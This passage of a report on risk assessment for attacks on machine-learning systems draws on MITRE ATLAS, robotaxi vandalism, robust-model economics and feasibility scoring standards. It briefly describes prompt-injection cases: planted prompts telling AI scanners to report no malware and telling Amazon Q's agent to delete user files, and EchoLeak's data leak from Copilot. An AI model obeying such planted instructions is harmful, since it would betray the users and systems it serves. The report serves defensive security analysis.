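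The collection is also growing for reasons unrelated to attackers. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 case studies in September 2025, and the number doubled in the next ten months. Of the 35 new ones, 27 are exercises, many of them attacks on AI agents and assistants. Researchers had new products to attack, and MITRE had made it easier to submit cases. Either could produce such an increase without any change in crime.

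The two databases can classify the same event differently. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish malware under one of the invented names. The AI Incident Database lists this as an incident, while MITRE calls it an exercise.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means that it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" is the next level, and "Realized" means that it has been seen in real attacks. MITRE gives only a "Feasible" grade to searching journals and conference proceedings for useful information, probably because reading them leaves no trace. The grades usefully summarize the evidence, but a low grade can't show that attackers don't use a technique.

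### Failures and unnoticed successes

Some direct evidence supports two of the four explanations. In three of the 18 incidents, the attack failed at least in part. The phishing pages got past the model that recognises logos, but MITRE says other parts of the detector flagged them. The other two incidents involved planted instructions. Check Point found malware containing a prompt that told AI-based scanners to report no malware, but the prompt didn't work on the models Check Point tested. In July 2025, someone added a prompt to the Amazon Q programming tool that told its AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered tool to users, but a syntax error kept the prompt from running.

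By contrast, at least 25 of the 50 exercises involve planted or manipulated prompts, and the researchers succeeded in most of them. Real attackers may be worse at this than researchers, but their successes may also go unnoticed. Someone who reads the code can find a planted prompt whether or not it works, but the victim may see no sign of a successful one. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant could send out private data even if the victim never opened the attacker's email.

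Several of the recorded successful attacks lasted a long time. Attackers used exposed installations of Ray, a program for running AI workloads on many computers, for at least seven months before the security company Oligo discovered the attacks. The man with the wigs filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. These delays understate the problem, because the record contains only the attacks that someone eventually found.

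The number of victims who keep quiet is harder to measure. MITRE names a reporter for 17 of the 18 incidents. Eight of these reporters are security companies, which benefit from publishing what they find, and six are the owners of the attacked product or service. Customers harmed by an attack hardly appear among them. A company that discovers someone has fooled a detector it bought has little to gain from telling the public.

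### What practitioners could have noticed

Surveys of people who work with machine learning might reveal attacks that never reached a database, but only if the respondents could have recognised an attack. The older studies suggest that many couldn't. In 2020, Kumar and others interviewed people at 28 organisations, including incident responders, whom one would expect to record an attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems.

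Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviews later work with similar findings. In a study of 72 people by Boenisch and others, almost two thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks they were asked about, including evasion and poisoning. Appel also writes that attacks on machine-learning systems happen much more often than many practitioners realise. This may well be true, but she gives no number, and nobody could get one by surveying people who don't notice attacks.

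Even people who notice an incident may misclassify it. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews by Bieringer and others at small companies, where participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. If someone steals a password in order to query a model, one respondent may report an attack on AI and another may not.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom said they had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The question was about weaknesses that someone could exploit, not whether anyone had exploited them, so the result is not an incident rate, though figures like it are sometimes quoted as one. Some answers were about the privacy of training data or the reverse engineering of embedded devices.

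The sample is also far too small to estimate a rate. Even if the 12 people were a random sample, five out of 12 would be compatible with a true share from about 15% to 72%. But they were volunteers the team recruited through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a message board for university alumni. The results appeared in 2026 but are weak evidence about that year. Some of the reported percentages, such as 64% and 95%, are impossible with 12 people, so a few answers may be missing.

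The survey is more useful as evidence of what people look for. Kakkad and colleagues asked the eight respondents who knew about neural networks which attack on these networks was most fitting. Five chose poisoned training data, two chose altered inputs and one chose reverse engineering. Someone who expects poisoning will check the training data, but may treat a wrong answer from the deployed model as an ordinary error.

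What respondents can see also depends on their job. A developer sees the model's errors on test data, but may never see the inputs that customers send. A security analyst sees alerts, but a successful evasion doesn't trigger any. Someone who reviews the deployed model's confirmed mistakes and still has the original inputs would be best placed to notice an attack. Unless a survey includes a question about whether the company employs such a person, researchers can't know whether a company that reports no attacks had none or didn't look for them.

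### The better records of software flaws

Security teams have much better records for ordinary software. When researchers find a flaw in a program, it usually gets a number in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Companies run sensors that detect attempts to exploit known flaws, and can match each attempt to the flaw's CVE number. These records show that attackers exploit a small minority of published flaws, so it would not be surprising if most published attacks on models also went unused.

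The same records also make forecasts possible. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. For each flaw $i$, it uses a set of features $x_i$, such as the flaw's age, the vendor and whether anyone has published working attack code. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the sensors recorded exploitation in the period and 0 if they didn't. From past cases, the system learns a function

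$$p(x_i) \approx P(y_i = 1 \mid x_i)$$

and applies it to flaws whose outcome is still unknown. A month later, anyone with the sensor data can check the forecast. The outcomes aren't perfect, since a 0 only means that no sensor saw an attack, but there are enough recorded attacks to learn from.

Nobody could train a comparable system for adversarial examples on the data in ATLAS. It has only five incidents in which someone made inputs to fool a model, and one of those is a tool for sale. Training would also require a list of all the opportunities that attackers ignored, to compare with those five.

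A numbered list of flaws in models is hard to make because nearly every model makes mistakes on some altered inputs, whereas a software flaw is usually a particular fault that a developer can fix. Only six of the 68 case studies in ATLAS mention a CVE number in their descriptions. Five concern AI assistants, agents and other software around models. The sixth is for an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, in which researchers trained a copy of the model and used it to write emails that the filter scored favourably. Even in this case, the product had a more ordinary weakness, because it left the model's scores in the email headers, where the researchers could collect them.

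Sensors would also have trouble detecting these attacks. Attacks on a software flaw often contain a recognisable sequence of commands, but an adversarial example can look different for every input and every model, so a sensor that detects one won't necessarily detect the next.

A weakness can go unreported when people disagree about whether it is a flaw. The program Ray lets anyone who can reach it run code without logging in. Its maintainer, Anyscale, says this is a deliberate design for use in safe networks, so the CVE entry is marked as disputed and automated scans don't report the problem, even though attackers have used it. Mobileye likewise saw no flaw when its system accepted a phantom road sign. A manufacturer that regards such an error as correct behaviour has no reason to count how often it happens.

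A lack of recorded attacks is sometimes useful evidence that none happened. MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited EchoLeak before Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft runs the service, knew exactly which weakness to look for and could search its own logs for signs of its use. If Microsoft did search, a report like this is much stronger evidence than the absence of a case study.

### When attacks become cheaper

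Even a complete record would describe attackers who worked with the tools and targets of their time. The seven ATLAS incidents that date from 2022 or earlier include chatbot vandalism, fraud and phishing, but no attack on an AI assistant or agent. Of the seven that date from 2025 or later, six involve language models or software that connects to them. Someone who forecast from the earlier incidents would have missed most of the later ones. That change came mainly from new targets, but old records could be just as misleading if attacks came to require less money or effort.

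Turning a paper into a working attack may become easier. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to rebuild the attacks they tested on cars, and an attacker without their training might have given up. If an AI agent can do this work, the attacker needs less skill and time.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures nearly this ability. A language model has to implement attacks, without human help, on published defences against adversarial images, and its score for each defence is the attack's success rate. The task is real work rather than the simplified exercise that many benchmarks use, since a model that broke these defences would produce results of the kind that researchers publish.

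The benchmark's creators chose this task because they thought it would be hard but manageable for the models of early 2025. Even experts struggle to evaluate a defence properly, but people generally consider these defences much easier to break than traditional security systems. The creators therefore treat the benchmark as a lower bound on a model's ability to exploit other AI systems. That is reasonable for attacks that need optimisation, but a low score wouldn't show that an agent is harmless, because it could still blur logos, as phishers do, without implementing any algorithm.

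The effect on a feasibility rating could be large. An attack that needs an expert and up to six months scores 6 points for expertise and 17 for time on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, and the total of 23 means low feasibility. If an agent let a proficient person do the same in a week, the total would fall to 4, which means high feasibility, without any new attack appearing in a database.

An agent can't reduce every factor so easily. Suppose the attack also requires strictly confidential knowledge of the product, which adds 11 points. The two totals become 34 and 15, and feasibility rises only from very low to medium. The benchmark covers defences for digital images, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can print a sticker that works on a moving car, or obtain the traffic data needed to imitate a company's intrusion detector. Malware detectors are more exposed, because an agent can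 change the malware, test it and try again entirely on a computer. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described had already automated that cycle.

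## Motivation and cheaper alternatives

Attackers may never use an easy attack, either because they don't want its effect or because something simpler achieves the same thing. Critics of adversarial-example research mostly make the second argument, that attackers take the easiest route to a goal and that fooling a model is rarely the easiest.

Suppose an attacker values a goal at $V$ and could reach it by route $a$ or route $b$. Route $a$ succeeds with probability $q_a$ and costs $C_a$, which includes time, equipment and the risk of punishment, so its expected gain is $q_a V - C_a$. If $a$ is the more expensive route, the attacker prefers it only when

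$$(q_a - q_b)\,V > C_a - C_b$$

When both routes are equally reliable, the left side is zero and the attacker takes the cheaper one, however valuable the goal. When their reliability differs, the choice can depend on the goal's value. If an adversarial attack costs $5,000 and works 90% of the time, while a crude one costs $100 and works 50% of the time, an attacker who values the goal at more than $12,250 should choose the adversarial attack. The critics' argument is therefore weakest for the attackers who value the goal most.

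### Removed and painted signs

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could simply knock a stop sign over. The attacker could also unscrew the sign or paint over it, and either attack scores close to 0 on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale, which rates as highly feasible. An adversarial sticker that takes an expert a month to design gets the same rating, even though the critics consider the difference between these attacks decisive.

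The existence of an easier attack doesn't lower the risk, because analysts base the feasibility rating on the most feasible attack path. If the threat is that a car drives through a junction because it detected no stop sign, the rating is already high since someone could remove the sign, whatever the analyst concludes about attacks that use stickers.

The cheaper attack, removing the sign, changes which defence is worth paying for. A detector that resists stickers still can't detect a missing sign, but a map of sign locations could help against both attacks.

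### Cones, eggs and fireworks

Robotaxis (driverless taxis) provide better evidence than hypothetical vandals, because people have attacked them repeatedly and reporters have described how. In July 2023 a group of San Francisco activists called Safe Street Rebel disabled cars from both operators, Waymo and Cruise, by placing traffic cones on them. A member told Curry (2023), in *San Francisco group placing traffic cones on self-driving cars to disable them*, that residents had never had a say in the cars' expansion, which the state regulator was about to vote on. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and put the cone gently on the hood. A reporter for Mission Local watched the group stop one Waymo and one Cruise within 45 minutes. Company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

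Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as a construction hazard that the car can't pass. The car may therefore stop because the software has recognised the cone correctly, so the cone doesn't have to fool a model.

A person can stop a driverless car, just as a cone can. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) relays a New York Times report about a man who punched at a Waymo's windows for six minutes in January 2026, with three passengers inside. Support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and said that no override was available. The car drove off only once the man had stepped far enough away. On 9 May 2026 a man stopped another Waymo in San Francisco by grabbing its bumper, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. He and a second man took turns hitting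 the windscreen. World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗* reports that the passenger asked the support team to move the car, but the team refused because something was blocking it.

In Denver, one man attacked Waymo cars about 30 times in the three months after the company started service there in September 2026. He stopped in front of the cars, put cones around them "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving" and threw eggs at them, according to the police report quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*. Prosecutors at first declined to file charges because they saw no damage. On 3 December, Stumpf wrote in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating. Reports of the cost differ. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would come to at least $24,000 for 30 attacks,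 while Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* gives about $2,000 in total.

Other attackers destroyed the cars. On 10 February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed a Waymo's windows and threw in a firework, and the car burned out (Aktuálně.cz, *Rozvášněný dav se vrhl na elektrický autonomní taxík. Auto zcela shořelo*, 2024). People in Los Angeles vandalised several more during immigration protests in June 2025. Fortune (2025) cites estimates that each car costs $150,000 to $200,000.

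These cases fit the critics' argument well. Someone who wants to stop a robotaxi doesn't need an adversarial pattern when a cone is enough. But most of these attackers wanted to stop or damage a car, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about someone who wants to cause a crash. The closest evidence on that is a remark, relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, that people have reportedly tried to run Waymos off the road, which also takes no knowledge of machine learning. Conspicuous methods are also more likely to be reported, so a sticker that made a car brake for no visible reason might not make the news the way a burning car does.

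### The price of a robust model

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) treats protection against adversarial attacks as a business decision. A company can train a robust model, one that adversarial examples don't easily fool, but such a model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. The company therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the protection.

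Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of predictions in which someone is attacking. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, whereas the robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as any others. The two models cost the same when

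$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to

$$z = p\,A$$

The acceptable loss of accuracy is thus the attack rate times the ordinary model's accuracy. In Raff and colleagues' example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. The robust model may lose 0.95 percentage points, so it is worth building only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

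Training costs raise the bar further. Raff and colleagues write that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. If $D$ is the extra training cost per prediction, an error has to cost more than

$$\frac{D}{pA - z}$$

Suppose robust training adds $1 million to the cost of a model that makes 100 million predictions, or one cent per prediction. In the example above, if robust training lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, it saves money only if an error costs more than about $2.20. If it lowers accuracy by a full point, it loses money no matter how much an error costs.

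Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models. They also write that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, but their formula implies the opposite, because the acceptable loss grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, $A$.

The more important weakness is the assumption of equal costs. Raff and colleagues accept that it's unrealistic. A borrower whom a model approves by mistake may repay the money, while a fraudster may have moved it abroad, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. With $k = c_a/c_n$, the break-even condition becomes

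$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}$$

If a successful attack does 10 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the robust model in the example needs to be only 86.3% accurate. If it does 100 times as much, 47.3% is enough. The recommendation can therefore change even when the number of attacks stays the same. The paper's simplified equation for unequal harms leaves out a factor of $z$, so it's safer to start from the full one.

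Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%. If a missed attack is as bad as an ordinary error, that trade is worthwhile only if attackers made at least 2% of all files. If a missed attack is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.02%. The true thresholds are higher, because these figures assume the defence stops every attack, and it doesn't.

Raff and colleagues suggest putting a limit on $p$ by checking a random sample of predictions against carefully verified labels. The auditor doesn't have to recognise an attack, because every successful one appears as an error. This works well for unnoticed attacks, but only if they are common. A model with 99% accuracy makes ordinary errors in 1% of cases, so the audit can't show that successful attacks are much rarer than that. In the Gmail example, the company would need to measure a rate 50 times lower.

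The model also treats $p$ as fixed, although the critics' main point is that attackers adapt. If attackers respond to a robust model by switching to another route, the company pays for the defence and still suffers the loss. But an unprotected model may attract more attackers over time.

### Ratings by attack and access

Raff and colleagues then rate nine combinations of attack and access, using their own judgement to estimate the parameters. A grey-box attacker knows some details of the model, and an inversion attack extracts information about the model or its training data:

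| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" attacks are unlikely unless the company is negligent, and "impractical" ones require so much information that the cost to the attacker is unreasonable. "Solvable" attacks have a good defence that doesn't require a robust model. For training data extraction, that defence is differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to the results so that they reveal little about any one record.

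Attackers may have easier ways to reach their goal than a white-box attack, which requires full knowledge of the model. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could alter the medical record with less effort. Malware authors can use packing, an easy and widely available way to hide a program's contents, instead of calculating an adversarial example.

But attackers don't always have to break in to get white-box access, as the attacks on Gmail's published model and Cylance's antivirus product show. Cylance is one of the paper's own cases, and Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" in that case. The column should have separated secret models from those an attacker can buy or download.

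### Eight supposedly real-world cases

Raff and colleagues also examined eight attacks, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS, that people had described as real-world or practical. They had six objections to such cases:

1. The attacker would have to pass up an easier way to the same goal.
2. The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it without machine learning.
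4. Researchers tested it only in an academic setting, not on a full system.
5. Researchers carried it out under realistic conditions but without malice, so it isn't clear who would want to.
6. A third party reported the weakness and the company responded, with no confirmed malicious use.

| Case | Objections |
|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to fool Cylance | 6 |
| Copying a translation model through its API | 2, 4, 5 |
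| Face-recognition code and data left exposed online | 6 |
| Printed sticker on a hat to avoid face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter with a copied model | 2, 6 |
| Tax fraud in China with faked face videos | 3 |
| Microsoft's Bing allegedly copying Google's search results | None |
| Sound played to fool a speaker-verification system | 2, 3, 4 |

The objection about easier alternatives applies to only one of the eight cases, the hat. The sixth objection is hardly an objection to feasibility, since Raff and colleagues say attackers have clear abilities and reasons to carry out such attacks. The third is advice to the defender, and it did not help the Chinese tax office, which lost $77 million.

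The second objection is often the strongest, but it depends on the goal the analyst imagines for the attacker. Raff and colleagues say that a sticker on a hat draws attention to someone who wants to stay unrecognised. This is true if a guard is watching, but not if nobody looks at the pictures until later. They also dismiss the translation attack because it copied one language pair, and copying every pair such a service supports would take over 5,000 attacks. But a thief might need only one pair, or could translate everything through English, which would require copying about one pair per language.

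### Model theft since 2023

Raff and colleagues criticized model stealing most strongly, calling it "problematically unrealistic". They asked whether it wouldn't be easier for attackers to build their own version. In their view, a stolen model can at best equal the original, so the thief always stays behind the owner.

In 2026, Anthropic and US agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale copying. If the accusations are even roughly right, the 2023 prediction was wrong about large language models.

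The accused developers build their own models and allegedly use answers from American ones as additional training data, so it was a mistake to treat stealing and building as alternatives. They need data that costs less to obtain than to produce themselves, not a perfect copy of a model. They could also surpass any one of the models they copy from, because they can learn from several and add their own work.

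The argument still makes sense for a small model that a competitor could easily rebuild. But the paper's own list already included Google's 2011 accusation that Bing copied its search results, the only case to which Raff and colleagues had no objection.

They write that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in if a company improves only its ordinary security, and they recommend long-term plans for robustness. They think governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models are already at special risk.

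### When the cheaper attack isn't a substitute

A simpler attack can replace an adversarial one only if it achieves the same goal. The clearest cases where it can't are those that require a machine to make a mistake that people don't. The advertisers on Chinese social media needed customers to see their pictures and detectors to miss them, so they couldn't leave the pictures out. Similarly, removing a stop sign endangers every driver at the junction, while a sticker on it might affect only cars that rely on a camera, so an attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer would have a reason to prefer the sticker.

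Stealth and deniability can also justify extra effort. The cone activists wanted publicity, but someone who plans to hurt a particular person would rather not be seen. Waymo's cameras record anyone who comes near, and the Denver police had pictures of the man and his car. Someone who alters a sign at night doesn't have to approach the victim's car, and investigators may take a sticker for graffiti, while a missing sign is easier to notice and replace.

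Cheap physical attacks are also hard to scale. Someone has to be there to place each cone, and the Denver man managed about 30 attacks in three months against a fleet of over 100 cars. By contrast, a sticker could affect every vulnerable car that passes it, and the text that fooled Cylance worked on hundreds of malicious files. At that scale, the cost of developing an attack hardly matters because the attacker pays it only once.

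None of this shows that anyone will attack road signs for these reasons. But the objection that there's an easier way is incomplete until the analyst says which goal the easier way achieves.

### How standards treat motive

Common Criteria describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, although it assigns points only for effort. Evaluators using the final draft of the ISO/IEC version likewise report the five effort factors but not motivation.

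The developer considers motive earlier, when deciding whether a product needs evaluation and how strong an attacker it should resist. People who write a protection profile, a set of security requirements for a type of product, may even quantify motivation, since they know where the product will be used. It is sensible to treat motive and effort separately, because motive helps to determine which attackers matter and effort determines what they can do.

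The feasibility levels of ISO/SAE 21434, as Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe them, leave out motive too. itemis explains that a motivated attacker carries out a step as soon as they have the means. This assumes a motivated attacker, which is reasonable for car theft but disputed for stickers on stop signs. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *PSP Framework*, also question whether feasibility models from information technology suit vehicles.

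NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) does rate likelihood. According to a summary by Rolling Thunder Security, it has a five-level scale for how likely someone is to start an attack. At the top level, the attack is almost certain and the adversary's capability, intent and targeting are very strong. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out could therefore get a low likelihood under NIST's method and a high feasibility under ISO/SAE 21434 without contradiction, because the two ratings measure different things.

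IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, includes motivation in its security levels. Level 2 is for deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation, while level 4 is for those with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation. These qualities rise together across the levels, but the man in Denver had no special skills or equipment and still came back about 30 times.

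### Should a risk rating include motive?

The best reason to include motive in a feasibility rating is that no company can defend against everything. A rating based on effort alone does not show which attacks to address first, because a cone, a piece of tape and a ready-made adversarial sticker all rate as highly feasible. Only the cone is known to have been used repeatedly against robotaxis, so an operator with a limited budget should probably deal first with people who block its cars.

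Motives are hard to estimate, even after an attack. The Denver man's car belonged to a fleet leased to Lyft drivers, so Jalopnik assumes he was angry about lost income, which is plausible but still a guess. In July 2026 another man climbed onto a Waymo in Los Angeles and tore parts out of it, and International Business Times Australia's *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* found no explanation from the police or the company. Common Criteria adds that an asset's value is a poor guide to motivation because it is subjective.

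Attackers' motives can also change during a car's lifetime, which is often more than a decade. In 2023 the San Francisco activists opposed the expansion of robotaxi services. Two years later, people burned robotaxis during protests about immigration. An engineer designing the cars before then could hardly have predicted this. One person's behaviour can change too. Hoodline (2025) reports on a man charged over four incidents that began with placing cones on sensors and escalated to stomping through windscreens with passengers inside.

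Motive and effort are also related. Common Criteria notes that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the necessary expertise and resources. For an easy attack, such as throwing an egg, a slight grudge or boredom may be enough. A low estimate of motivation is therefore least reassuring for the easiest attacks.

Rare attackers who want to kill people are the hardest to assess. Suppose the chance that such an attacker strikes a given type of car is 0.1%, 1% or 10% a year. Over 15 years, the chance of at least one attack is about 1.5%, 14% or 79%. These risks are very different, but three years without an attack would be unsurprising in all three cases, because the chance of that is about 73% or higher in each. Studying the people who throw eggs wouldn't help much in working out which yearly chance is right.

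## How a feasibility rating can weigh publications against observed behaviour

An analyst rating the stop-sign sticker has a paper that reports success against a detector, a few tests on real cars, and almost no record of anyone using such a sticker to cause harm. The analyst can turn this evidence into a rating in at least three ways. The first is to use publications alone to score the effort an attack requires, and the second is to adjust that score to what an attacker would need on a real car. The third is to leave the effort score unadjusted and separately record how likely an attack is, based on observed behaviour and motive.

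These are scores for the sticker on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale. They are illustrative judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones:

| Factor | From the paper alone | If the attacker must obtain and test the target car |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (up to a week) | 4 (up to a month) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 6 (expert) |
| Knowledge of the item | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (easy) | 4 (moderate) |
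| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 4 (specialised) |
| Sum | 8 | 18 |
| Feasibility | High | Medium |

### Scoring from publications alone

Rebuilding the attack and computing a pattern against a public detector might take a week, though that is a guess. The attacker needs no secret information and no equipment beyond a computer and a printer. The sign is on a public road, and the attacker can reach it in a few minutes.

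The score for expertise has firmer support. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes an expert as someone who can implement a newly published attack from a paper, and a proficient attacker as someone who can only follow a procedure that somebody else has worked out. Eykholt and colleagues didn't release their code, so an attacker would have to be an expert. If working code were available, the expertise score would fall to 3 and the total to 5.

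The sum of 8 is six points below the medium band, so small disagreements about the scores don't change the rating. A need for confidential knowledge (7 points) would move it to medium, and an elapsed time of five weeks (17 points) would move it to low.

This policy is quick and can be used before the car exists. There is also a good argument for starting with it. Breier and Hou propose that analysts give a component no credit for resisting a hardware attack until there is evidence that it does. A car maker that has never tested its camera with adversarial stickers likewise has no reason to assume that the camera resists them.

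But the policy gives the same score of 8 to every car with a camera, including cars on which Wang and colleagues' copies of the stickers failed in every run. It also misses attacks that nobody publishes as research, such as the traffic cone, which no analyst would have found by reading papers on adversarial examples.

### Adjusting the score to the target car

An attacker who wants a sticker that works on one particular model of car has to get hold of that car, print several patterns, drive past them and rework the ones that fail. The driving takes only hours, so most of the month goes into reworking the patterns. The attacker also needs the car and a quiet road for longer than the few minutes it takes to put up a sticker, so the window of opportunity is moderate.

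The equipment score is the most debatable. ENISA's guide classes equipment by purchase price, as standard up to €10,000 and specialised up to €200,000. By that measure, most new cars are specialised. But the guide also mentions rental as a reason to reconsider the classification of more expensive equipment, and anyone with a driving licence can rent an ordinary car.

Three scores differ between the two columns. Changing any one of them gives a sum of 11 or 12, which is still high feasibility. Changing any two gives 14 or 15, which is medium. The analyst therefore has to be right about at least two of the three to justify a medium rating.

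The medium rating may also include the car twice, once as access and once as equipment. Breier and Hou warn against such double counting. The sum is 14 if the analyst counts the car only as access and 15 if the analyst counts it only as equipment. Both sums give a medium rating, though 14 is barely enough. If the analyst decides that renting a car is too easy to count at all, the sum falls to 11 and the rating returns to high.

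A car maker may want to lower the rating further because published patterns failed on its car. The scale has no factor for success rate, but a low success rate can mean more work. If each new pattern has a chance $q$ of working on the car, independently of the others, the number of patterns needed for a 95% chance that at least one works is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If one pattern in ten works, $n$ is 29. At the pace of Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests, an attacker could test 29 patterns in an afternoon, so a 90% failure rate would barely change the score for time. If no pattern of this type can fool the car, however, the attacker could test forever without success. A handful of failed tests isn't enough to tell which case applies.

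Evaluators rarely spend more than three months attacking a product. ENISA's guide sensibly lets them add points for a longer attack only if they can extrapolate the time from measurements or analysis, not intuition. A tester who gave up on a car after a month therefore shouldn't record "more than six months" without such evidence.

### Recording likelihood separately

Neither column of the table records what attackers have done. Two analysts who agree on the five effort scores will both get 8, even if one knows of a thousand sticker attacks and the other knows of none.

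Observed attacks can still change the score indirectly. If criminals put a ready-made pattern online, the next attacker needs less time and skill. If investigators find that vandals got the same effect with tape, there is a new and easier attack path. In both cases the score changes because the analyst has learned that an attack takes less effort, regardless of how many attacks have occurred.

Under the third policy, the sticker keeps its effort score of 8 and its feasibility rating of high. A second entry might read: "There is no recorded use against cars. A successful attack could easily go unnoticed. Few attackers are likely to want this effect, but one who does could kill people." There is little basis for a number, because there are far too few records of sticker attacks to make a forecast like those of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System.

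The standard has a place for the second entry. After rating a risk, the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain it. As Breier and Hou explain, a company that retains a risk because of certain assumptions records them as a cybersecurity claim, which it can monitor. "Nobody is doing this yet" is such an assumption. If somebody starts, the company has to reconsider its decision, but it doesn't have to rate the sticker as easier to make.

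The second entry can also help the company decide which of several highly feasible attacks to deal with first. The policy's weakness is that people may confuse the entries. A busy manager may read "no recorded use" as "low risk", even though the entry includes a warning that the record is poor.

### The first attacker and the next one

A sticker can be hard to design but easy to copy, and a single effort score can't express both. Smart-card evaluators therefore score an attack in two phases. Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another device, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does this by following a script from the first phase. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the industry document behind ENISA's guide, explains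 that people who rely on a certificate need to know how much effort each phase takes, for instance once somebody has published a script online.

ENISA's guide gives separate points for the two phases:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
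| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |

The guide also scores knowledge and the number of samples, and has higher levels for some factors. Time counts for more in exploitation, which makes sense because every new attacker has to spend it again. The points come from a February 2025 draft, but ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024, since updated) lists a final text dated 16 December 2025 as the applicable version.

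An expert might spend five weeks designing a patch with a rented car, after which anyone can print it and stick it on a sign within an hour. Identification scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for the car, for a total of 13. Exploitation scores 2, all for the printer. The required knowledge is public in both phases and the attacker needs fewer than ten cars, so neither adds points.

Smart-card evaluators then add the scores for the two phases, which gives the patch a total of 15. A smart card needs at least 16 points to count as resistant even to attackers with basic potential, according to *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips. The patch would therefore be a serious finding on that scale.

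The automotive scale gives very different ratings depending on which attacker the analyst considers. The patch's designer scores 17 for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for opportunity and 4 for equipment, for a total of 31, which means very low feasibility. Someone who downloads the finished patch scores 1 for access to the sign and 0 for everything else, which means high feasibility.

The smart-card total has a drawback too. An attack that scores 13 for identification and 2 for exploitation gets the same 15 as one that scores 2 and 13, but only the first takes almost no effort to repeat once someone publishes it. A car maker that borrows the method should therefore keep both subtotals as well as the total.

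ENISA's guide assumes that the first attacker shares everything with the next one. A footnote calls this the worst case and points out that rival criminal groups may not share an attack they hope to profit from. Researchers do publish their attacks, but a paper doesn't always include everything needed to repeat one. A layman can use a pattern that is ready to print, but if the paper describes only the method, the next attacker still has to be an expert and redo much of the work.

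The patch must also work on the next attacker's target. All cars of one model with the same software will probably react to it in much the same way, so a follower who attacks that model can skip the testing. A follower who attacks another model may have to repeat the testing, and the score could return to 18. Breier and Hou propose a similar default for hardware attacks. Their default is to rate the follower unless there is evidence that an attacker has to repeat the preparatory work on each unit, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade.

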